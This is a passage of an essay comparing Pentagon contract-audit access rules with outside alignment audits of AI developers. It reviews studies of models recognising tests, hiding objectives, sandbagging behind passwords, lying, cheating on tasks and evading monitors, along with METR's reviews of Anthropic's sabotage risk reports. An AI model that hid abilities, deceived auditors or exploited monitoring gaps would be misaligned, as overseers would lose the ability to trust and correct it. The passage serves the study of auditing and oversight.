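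An alignment auditor with a right to request "relevant" test records could have the same problem. Without a full list of the tests and a sentence or two on each, the auditor would have to guess what to ask for. The number of findings in a report also depends on how the company writes it. GAO found that one contractor reported only its most serious problems and routinely had two to four findings per report, while other companies had multiple reports with more than ten.

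DCAA still had some leverage without a subpoena. When a company withheld its internal audits, DCAA could report that it had been unable to establish whether the company's controls worked, and treat this as a deficiency in itself. The company that refused all access received such a finding, even though it had supplied lists of planned audits and summaries of the three that DCAA requested. Another company dropped its ban and allowed read-only access after DCAA's coordinator challenged the policy in 2009. A third agreed to share more after an adverse finding, but auditors at one office said that it continued to refuse them. This method works only if the finding has consequences for the company. A contractor's biggest customer reads DCAA's reports, but an AI developer can often ignore an auditor who reports being unable to reach a conclusion.

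### Section 832 and the limits on use

GAO recommended that DCAA track its requests and appoint a contact person for each company. The Pentagon largely agreed, but doubted that these steps would secure full access, and thought that even a subpoena might fail. In March 2012 DCAA asked Congress to clarify its rights. It argued that it needed contractors' internal audits and investigations to evaluate the business systems it relies on in its other audits, such as the accounting system that produces a contractor's bills.

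A draft Senate provision would have clarified DCAA's access to the reports and supporting materials. It would also have let the government count a refusal against the contractor when assessing those systems, according to the committee report reproduced in Wifcon's *Department of Defense Access to, Use of, and Safeguards and Protections*. Congress removed that consequence from the final text, section 832 of the defence authorisation act for 2013, and kept only an order for DCAA to revise its guidance. Auditors must now record in writing why they need a report, and keep a copy of the request and the company's response, including any reasons for refusal.

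Section 832 also limits DCAA's use of an internal audit report to evaluating the company's internal controls and the reliability of the related business systems. If a report mentioned a quarrel among executives, for example, the auditors could not use it to start an unrelated inquiry. In return, a contractor whose controls DCAA finds sound should face less testing in later audits. Internal audits can support that finding but cannot be its only basis.

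Contractors' lawyers saw no new duty for their clients to cooperate. National Law Review's *Smash Grab Redux* concluded that Congress had "stopped short of giving DCAA actual authority to demand such reports". That seems right, because the section mostly sets out how DCAA must document its requests and restricts how it may use what it receives.

The agency was slow to follow even these rules. GAO's *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2014) sampled eight requests at random and found that none had complete records of all three required documents. DCAA's manual explained in detail how to physically secure the reports but did not define authorised uses until May 2015, when the agency added a definition and examples. That month, Inside Government Contracts' *DCAA's 4th Annual Report to Congress Will Look Familiar to Many* (2015) noted that DCAA still named lack of access to internal audits as a significant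 challenge.

### Would access make companies less candid?

The contractors' best argument is that internal auditors are useful only if they can be blunt. A manager who knows that the government will read a report may ask for milder wording or not order the audit at all. The government then gets a worse report, and the company loses a way of finding its own mistakes. The Fourth Circuit acknowledged this concern in the first Newport News case, noting that internal auditing may depend on "the candor that confidentiality allows". Contractors also worried that government auditors would use the reports for fishing expeditions. Redstone GCI's *DCAA Access to Internal Audits* describes the limits on the reports' use as an attempt to ease that fear.

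The argument for giving outside auditors access to a company's internal audits is that they cannot judge its controls without knowing what the company found when it tested them. Government auditing standards require auditors to evaluate those controls, including the work of the internal auditors. A company that finds forty false time cards and corrects the cause is in a better state than one that finds forty and does nothing, but the time cards alone may not show the difference.

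There is little evidence on how much access reduces candour. Six of the seven companies in GAO's 2011 study already shared some reports with DCAA. GAO itself read 470 reports from six companies and saw clear findings in them, often with an explanation of cause and effect. Lockheed Martin officials supported giving DCAA the company's reports to the extent that DCAA could use them in its own reviews. So access evidently did not end useful internal audits. But GAO did not compare reports written before and after a company opened its files, and it could not have seen criticism that staff chose not to write down.

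Whether outside audits discourage thorough red-teaming probably depends on what happens to a team that reports a serious failure. If an auditor publishes the number of failures and newspapers rank developers by it, developers have good reason to search less thoroughly. Section 832 suggests a better arrangement, in which the auditor would use red-team records to judge how thoroughly the developer searched and whether it fixed what it found. A developer that did both well would face fewer outside tests. The auditor would still need an exception for failures that put the public in danger.

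### When auditors with access do poor work

DCAA's audits have also been badly flawed even when its auditors had plenty of access. In 2009 GAO reviewed 69 of the agency's audits and related assignments and found serious deficiencies in 65. Auditors had tested too little to support their conclusions, supervisors had planned and checked the work poorly, and in some cases the auditors' independence was compromised. DCAA withdrew 80 audit reports in connection with GAO's work. GAO blamed a management culture in which output and helping contracts move along took priority over protecting the public.

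The defence auditors had a statutory right to the records, which the courts backed, and they had offices inside the companies. They were civil servants, so the firms they audited did not pay their salaries. An alignment auditor who depends on a developer for future access, or who must finish before a product launch, may be under more pressure to be lenient.

Congress has since required outside checks on DCAA. Since October 2022 the agency can issue an unqualified finding on a contractor's past costs only if a commercial auditor has reviewed and passed DCAA's own work. Congress also imposed a deadline, which protects contractors from audits that never end. If DCAA does not issue findings within a year of receiving a proper cost submission, the audit counts as complete and further work stops, unless a senior Pentagon official grants a waiver. If the same rule applied to outside audits of AI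 developers, a developer would benefit from answering slowly, unless the deadline were extended by the time the auditor spent waiting for documents.

### Costs have rules that alignment lacks

Reviewers can fault a DCAA audit because there is wide agreement on what a good audit looks like. Federal rules list costs that the government will not reimburse, such as lobbying, entertainment and certain advertising. Other rules govern how to divide the rent of a shared warehouse between contracts. Congress has also told the Pentagon to set materiality standards, which are dollar amounts above which an error matters. Two auditors may still disagree about a bill, but they can identify the rule in dispute.

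Alignment auditors have no comparable rules. If a model disabled a monitoring script in three of 10,000 test runs, one auditor might call this a minor fault and another might see a reason to stop using the model. No accepted standard specifies which runs to count, how realistic the tests must be, or what rate is too high, so the two auditors could reach opposite verdicts even with access to all of the developer's files.

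Cost audits also rely on different evidence from alignment audits. A cost audit examines money that a company has already spent, and each payment leaves traces in several records, such as invoices, bank statements and tax returns. An alignment claim is usually also about what a model will do in situations that have not yet arisen. The records may not show this, in which case the auditor has to run new experiments on the model. The defence audit clause gives a right to read, copy and inspect, and allows the Comptroller General to interview staff, but it does not provide for such experiments.

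## Experiments on how much access an alignment audit needs

An alignment auditor's access to a model determines which new tests the auditor can run. As of January 2024, publicly known outside audits of leading proprietary models had used black-box access and summary documents such as model cards. Casper and colleagues argued that such audits could not be rigorous.

A black-box auditor has to guess which prompts matter, so the result depends on those guesses. The auditor also cannot distinguish the model's behavior from that of the system around it. If a chatbot refuses to write malware, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter that blocks the answer. This matters if the developer's own engineers use the model without the filter. An auditor with deeper access could test the model and the filter separately.

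Outside-the-box access helps an auditor decide what to test. If a training log shows that the developer rewarded a model for passing automated software tests, the auditor knows to check whether the model writes code that passes the tests but doesn't work.

Casper and colleagues built this case from earlier research on individual methods. They did not compare audits of the same model under different kinds of access, so they could not say how much each kind improves an audit.

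### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, weakens black-box audits because the auditor sees only how the model behaves in the test. A model that detects the test might behave well because it is being watched, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no real consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google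 models each scored higher than their predecessors.

A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently because of it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, so black-box tests can make a model look less safe than it is. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially. A false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one. An outside auditor would need records of real use to repeat the comparison between tests and real use.

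Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 may be more sensitive to being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment on one task that tempted models to cheat. With an added line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. The added line also hints at what the test measures, so the result does not clearly conflict with OpenAI's.

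White-box access lets an auditor study a model's awareness of being tested. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). Anthropic also looks for this awareness in internal readings, which linked it to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed those choices, or in which direction.

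*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue a verdict on a frontier model's alignment. The model mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. An evaluator with white-box access could at least try to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and repeat the tests.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

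In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues compared auditors with different access in a game, which they described in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a model a hidden objective, reward hacking, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three of them found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*. A team with the model's weights and training data was among those that succeeded, while the team that could only query the model failed, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

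The result supports Casper and colleagues, but the evidence is weak. Only one team was limited to queries, so its failure could be due to skill or luck rather than access. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so its success does not show how much either contributed. The game also included no models without a hidden problem, so it did not test whether teams would report a problem where none existed.

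Marks and colleagues also introduced a black-box technique that later auditors have used. The auditor formats the prompt so that the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. Training may have taught the model to keep a secret when it answers as the assistant, but not when it writes as the user.

### Models that hide their abilities

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game that included innocent models. Sandbagging means concealing an ability during a test. For example, a model that can help build a weapon might answer questions about weapons badly. The game was a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic.

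A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. One of these, Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama that the red team had trained to imitate a much weaker Llama unless the prompt began with a password. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was the number of spaces used to indent the list of available tools. To attract suspicion to two of the other three models, the red team gave them odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages in the middle of an argument. The last model was a copy of the weaker Llama with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model that was underperforming.

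A blue team of three or four people first had 160 person-hours to find which of the five models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. They classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three models that were not sandbagging and concluded that only Cedar, which was sandbagging, was fit to deploy.

The blue team had evidence against Cedar in its activations. Their linear probes, simple classifiers trained to recognise deception, gave clearly raised scores for Cedar on many tests. But double negatives also set off the probes in other models, so the team did not trust the readings enough to act on them. Access to activations did not help in this case because the auditors could not reliably tell true alarms from false ones.

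In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They trained a suspect model repeatedly on one correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's confidence that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. They also became less suspicious of one innocent model. But they ran out of time to try the method on the hacking exercises or on the padded copy of the weaker Llama, and they wrongly lowered their suspicion of Oak. Two of their five final judgments were correct. Taylor and colleagues later found that the method would have raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, probably enough to expose it.

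Fine-tuning restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models, but it also improved some innocent ones. One innocent model gained 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. Fine-tuning may therefore be enough to check a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but not to check whether a model is deceiving its developer by hiding abilities, because an honest model may also improve with training.

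In its summary of its paper *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, the AI Security Institute notes that the promising methods need deeper access than outside evaluators often get. It also warns that fine-tuning on a correct answer may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where it is hard to demonstrate perfect performance. Many alignment questions are open-ended in this way. For example, it is hard to write a correct answer that shows how an agent should behave over a week of unsupervised programming.

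Black-box methods worked better in an earlier trial game with simpler models, for which the blue team had 40 person-hours. The blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, and falsely flagged no models. Those sandbaggers had learned from examples of a model told to perform badly, and some of their mistakes looked deliberate. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a weaker model.

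### An automated auditor with different tools

Three or four people can examine only a few models, so for AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent in place of human auditors. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Half of the models learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess.

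The auditor, Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses and succeeded if any of them identified the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

The most useful tools were black-box techniques in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts. The success rate rose to 58.0% when these prompts made the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format. It was 53.2% when the target wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when the target was forced to begin its reply with chosen words. Without the helper, these techniques worked no better than ordinary chat. The agent often failed to use them. It never tried raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

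White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by almost four percentage points for models with the stronger training. Altering activations to make a model more honest did worst of all, at 22.3%, partly because the models then admitted to faults they did not have and the auditor pursued these false leads.

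Some individual cases were more encouraging. One model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific legislation, and the auditor noticed this in only one of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded in eight runs when a tool that breaks activations down into recognisable concepts showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But with two of the helper-written black-box tools, it succeeded in 15.

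AuditBench weakens the assumption that auditors always do better with internal access, but it does not show that an ordinary customer account is enough. The best tools needed control over the raw format of the prompt, which a commercial chat service may not allow, so an access agreement would have to provide for it. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not test fine-tuning or access to training data, the forms of access that were associated with success in the two games. They acknowledge that a more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might make better use of the internal readings.

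### Trading access for queries and computing power

An auditor who cannot get deeper access might ask for more queries or more computing power instead. Goyal and colleagues tested whether these can make up for limited access. They trained small neural networks to act as the auditor and varied how much of the target model each network could see, how many queries or transcripts it had, and how many parameters it contained. They ran each combination 64 times. If two combinations gave equally good results, one resource could replace some of another.

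Their first task was to measure discrimination. They trained 1,650 small classifiers, each of which made a yes-or-no prediction from five numbers, one of them marking membership of a group. The auditor had to estimate the fairness gap, which is the difference between the average predictions for the two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

Increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided that the auditor's network was large enough. A larger network reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap depends entirely on the classifier's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them gains little from other kinds of access.

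In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The auditor had to detect the substitution in a population of 1,500 small classifiers. Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes that reversed the prediction but had similar confidence. An auditor that saw only the yes-or-no prediction did no better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.50, however many queries or parameters it had. Seeing the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05. The first layer probably helped because it retains more information about the input the model processed.

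No amount of extra querying replaced access in this task. But the result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. When Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes without matching the confidence, the raw score alone was enough for near-perfect detection. A developer could also try to fabricate the internal readings, but would have to make them consistent across many layers.

The third task, detecting lies, is closest to an alignment audit. Goyal and colleagues used transcripts from four open-weight language models (Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B). A user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as whether Bishkek is a city, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The auditor saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest auditor network.

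| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also activations from one layer near the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Also activations from five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

More transcripts made up for much, but not all, of the missing access. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no activations scored slightly below one with 100 transcripts and activations from a single layer. Deeper layers added little for most models, and a network 25 times larger added at most 0.035 to the score. An auditor might therefore accept activations from one layer instead of the whole model, at least for this task. Even limited access carries some risk to the developer. Goyal and colleagues cite researchers who worked out characteristics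 of a commercial model through its ordinary interface.

The benefit of full access also varied between models. With 3,000 transcripts and a smaller auditor network, the reply text alone gave 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral, so full access added much more for Mistral. A rule based on tests of Gemma would give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

### Unfamiliar lies

These scores are for the type of lie the auditor had trained on. Goyal and colleagues then tried the same auditors, without retraining, on three other types. In one, a model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question when the user stated a harmful purpose. In another, it chose a wrong answer under similar pressure. In the third, it misdescribed its own character, for example by claiming to be selfish. With full access and the most transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

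Deeper access sometimes lowered the auditor's score. When Llama chose wrong answers to dangerous questions, the auditor scored 0.57 with the text and word probabilities but 0.49, no better than guessing, with all the layers. Mistral's results were similar. But full access raised the score for Qwen's denials of knowledge from 0.63 to 0.87, and it also helped with misdescriptions of character. When the auditor could see activations, extra transcripts of the original type of lie slightly lowered its average score on unfamiliar lies.

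Goyal and colleagues suggest that the auditor learned details specific to its training examples. Every lie in those examples followed an instruction to deceive, so the activations may have revealed the instruction as well as the lie. An auditor that had learned to detect the instruction would miss a model that lied for some other reason. Word probabilities contain less of this detail, which may be why the auditor generalized better from them.

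### From these experiments to frontier models

An auditor of a frontier model is usually looking for a kind of deception that nobody has yet confirmed in that model, so the scores on unfamiliar lies are more relevant than the score of 0.99. Researchers know which replies in an experiment are lies because they set up the situations themselves. A developer can supply millions of real transcripts, but it cannot label the lies it has not noticed.

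Rare deception is also harder to find than a high AUROC suggests. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and a model lies once in 10,000 replies. Over those replies, the detector will flag about 500 honest ones and probably the lie. The auditor then has to investigate about 500 cases, which takes time and may require access to logs and staff.

Planted behaviours may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning can leave clear traces in a model's activations. White-box tools may therefore do better in experiments than on a model whose deception developed gradually in training. On the other hand, Taylor's red team trained its models to fool auditors. A model that started sandbagging on its own might have to reason about when to do it, and an auditor could then catch it by reading its chain of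 thought.

The two sandbagging models, the 56 AuditBench models and the largest models in the lie-detection task had about 70 billion parameters each, and none was close to the frontier of late 2026. Frontier models are probably better at recognising tests, and their activations may be harder to interpret, so the exact scores are a poor guide to how much access a frontier audit needs. The failures of black-box testing are more informative. If a modified Llama can hide an ability from a skilled team through 160 person-hours of work, a more capable model could presumably do so too. Finding nothing through a chat interface is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model has no hidden abilities or aims.

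For a frontier audit, the sandbagging game is a good reason to ask for permission to fine-tune the model and enough time to do so. AuditBench supports asking for control over the prompt format. The case for reading activations is weaker because they helped in some experiments and misled the auditor in others. The auditor would first have to test its interpretation of the activations on examples with known answers.

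None of these experiments separately measured the value of training records. In the small Google training run described earlier, the records helped explain why the model had stopped mentioning its shortcuts. Researchers could test this value by giving two teams the same model and letting only one read the training records.

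## METR's reviews of confidential evidence from AI companies

Since 2025, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has published several audits of commercial models. Nobody had planted faults in these models for the auditor to find.

METR sometimes reviews a developer's risk report, which presents an argument and evidence about how much danger the developer's models pose, and looks for errors and gaps. At other times, METR gathers evidence itself and reaches its own conclusion. Reviewing a risk report takes less time and access, but the developer chooses which questions to answer and which evidence to present, so the reviewer can show that an argument is weak but is less likely to discover a problem the developer left out.

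### The first review and its checklist

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor in the company's code or poisoning a successor's training data. The argument rested on three claims about Claude Opus 4: the model was unreliable at complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of independent work, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

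Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted draft of its sabotage risk report on August 20, 2025, with the proposed cuts marked. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the team also received sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for dangerous autonomy. The METR team could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared chat channel.

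METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions in writing, in order to learn about things the company had not thought to mention. One was that training had not directly penalised the model for reasoning about deception or reward hacking in its chain of thought. Another was that nobody had seen the model pretend to be less capable than it was during training. With such a list, a developer that wants to hide a problem the list covers has to lie about it rather than just leave it out. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object.

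METR then sought interviews with employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic issued an open call for volunteers, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time of the review, METR had interviewed only one person, which is a weak check on answers covering a model's entire training. That person's account showed no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

The checklist did expose a mistake, however. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The error mattered because a model under such pressure may learn to stop writing down its misbehaviour, as happened in the small Google training run described earlier. METR prompted this correction without access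 to weights or training logs, but Anthropic's own staff did the searching, so the method works only with a developer willing to look and report what it finds.

The same problem weakened one of Anthropic's arguments. The company had observed that mentions of reward hacking in the model's reasoning fell at the same rate as hacks in its code, and took this as evidence that the model was not learning to hide its hacks. METR replied that it was not obvious what rates to expect if the model were learning to hide them. Both rates also covered only the cases Anthropic had caught.

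METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, largely because Opus 4 had limited capabilities. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant and 17 minor issues. After Anthropic revised the report, the published review listed three significant and nine minor ones, some of them new.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions publicly. METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests with the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements with the report. It found the redactions small and justified. They covered details such as how Anthropic filtered its training data and how its models differed between generations.

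Only the information about differences between models was material to METR's assessment. It included an estimate of Opus 4's increase in "effective compute", the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in algorithms. A modest increase would make it less likely that the new model had unexpected abilities. At METR's suggestion, the public report disclosed that Anthropic had shared such an estimate, but not the figure. Readers therefore have to trust METR on this point, and METR had to rely on Anthropic because it could not directly verify the figure.

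### Objections that disappeared in private

METR's next review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), covered Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared an unredacted report and a draft internal critique, and answered questions on more than two dozen points. METR also reported that, in its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, it had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and Opus 4.5 in five, although the test set-ups and detection methods differed between the two models.

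METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had more doubts about the supporting argument. Anthropic claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its alignment tests. METR was "uncertain" about this claim, because the model could probably recognise many of the artificial scenarios and because Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor working before release would not have had that evidence.

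Some of the best criticism came from comparing documents. Anthropic's main evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited autonomy was a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. But according to the model's system card, a document that developers publish with a new model, five of the 16 had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them.

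Anthropic revised its report after reading METR's draft review, and METR then removed two significant and six minor objections. METR published reviews of both versions of the report and recommended the review of the original. Someone who read only the later review would not know how much weaker the argument was before outsiders criticised it.

METR dropped or softened other objections because of private answers that do not appear in the risk report:

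- **Refusals.** Opus 4.6 was less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR wanted an analysis of the cause, and withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained it privately.
- **Training incentives.** Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them, and that staff had done a basic check of those. METR downgraded a significant issue to a minor one.
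- **Covert tasks.** Anthropic had reported that the model was much better than its predecessors at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed. It then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably did worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to suspect undetected faults in the report's other experiments.

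The review itself tells readers about the failed scans and the flawed experiments, but not why the refusals declined.

Anthropic had cut five passages from the report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing any of them in full would have some downside for Anthropic without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though the company could have released some information from one passage with little downside. METR assessed only these cuts, not whether Anthropic should have published what it shared in private correspondence. A developer that wanted a favorable verdict could therefore leave an awkward fact out of the draft and tell the auditor about it privately.

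### Agreement with a conclusion and doubt about the evidence

In May 2026 METR reviewed a different part of Anthropic's case, on the risk that a model could automate research and development. This part mainly concerns what a model can do, rather than what it tends to do, which is the subject of an alignment claim. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic supplied further non-public material, and METR also used some it had received for an earlier review.

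METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't establish this. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. Anthropic's survey of how staff used the model had too few participants and overly coarse questions, and the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement partly on its own tests and on the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. As in March, it published separate reviews of the original report and of the changes Anthropic planned.

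Reporting that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate but misleading, because an auditor's best guess about whether a claim is true can differ from its verdict on whether the developer's evidence supports that claim. The verdict on the evidence is more useful for judging the developer's next report, when the auditor may not have weeks of public use to draw on.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, made eight claims about misalignment. One was that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another was that it was very unlikely that severe misalignment pervaded a model's behaviour without Anthropic's knowledge. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described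 their review as relatively lightweight.

Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. An argument based on limited capabilities is also unlikely to hold for long, because each new model is likely to be more capable than the last.

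The redactions mattered more in the October 2026 review. In 2025, METR had told readers that the redactions were justified and did not distort the picture. This time its reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, told readers that examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers still could not tell whether the monitoring had missed a few unusual cases or failed regularly.

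According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the public report described an instance in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour. Anthropic was evidently willing to publish some embarrassing facts, but readers of the redacted version cannot compare them with what the company withheld.

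### An assessment across four companies

In a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR set the question itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR assessed each company from February 16 to March 16, instead of assessing a single model at its release. This approach can cover models that a company's engineers use but customers do not.

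Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not need the companies' approval. It sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The public report could therefore include a criticism even if the company had kept the evidence for it confidential.

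METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess the agents' means, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

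To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public documents, private company reports and its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks meant to measure a model's tendencies. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The private reports were valuable because an outsider testing a model for a few weeks might never see a rare event that the company had already recorded.

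An agent's opportunity to misbehave depended heavily on its chain of thought. The most capable models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor that read the reasoning was likely to catch a complicated plot. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality and could fail. In a separate stress test, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for some weeks and found weaknesses in its monitoring, though current models would have found them very hard to exploit.

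METR based its view of the models' written reasoning partly on information from the companies, which said they had not *intentionally* trained that reasoning to look legible. They could still have done so by accident, and Anthropic's corrected checklist answer suggests that a company may not notice accidental pressure on the chain of thought until somebody asks it to check.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort by the company to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop in the following months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

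### What the four companies could keep out

METR listed several ways the pilot's terms let companies avoid criticism. A company could withdraw without public notice at any point before it approved the release of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company started the process and withdrew. METR had agreed not to disclose withdrawals, whereas the Pentagon's auditors treat a contractor's refusal to share records as a possible finding.

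Companies could also have their information removed or made anonymous. METR disclosed a removal only when it considered it highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it acknowledged was a subjective judgment. Some interesting details that supported its main points were removed without notice. Anonymity also leaves all four companies under little pressure to fix a weak monitoring system, because readers cannot tell which one has it.

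METR also admitted that its need for good working relationships had influenced the exercise. It tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies and was slow to challenge redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Any careful auditor might drop such claims, but the reluctance to challenge redactions is more troubling because only METR could object to them.

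### More access and heavier redaction

METR can publish more freely than before, but it also sees more evidence that it cannot share. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Evaluators would see material that Anthropic considered too dangerous or too commercially sensitive to publish, and would share their evidence and reasoning with the public.

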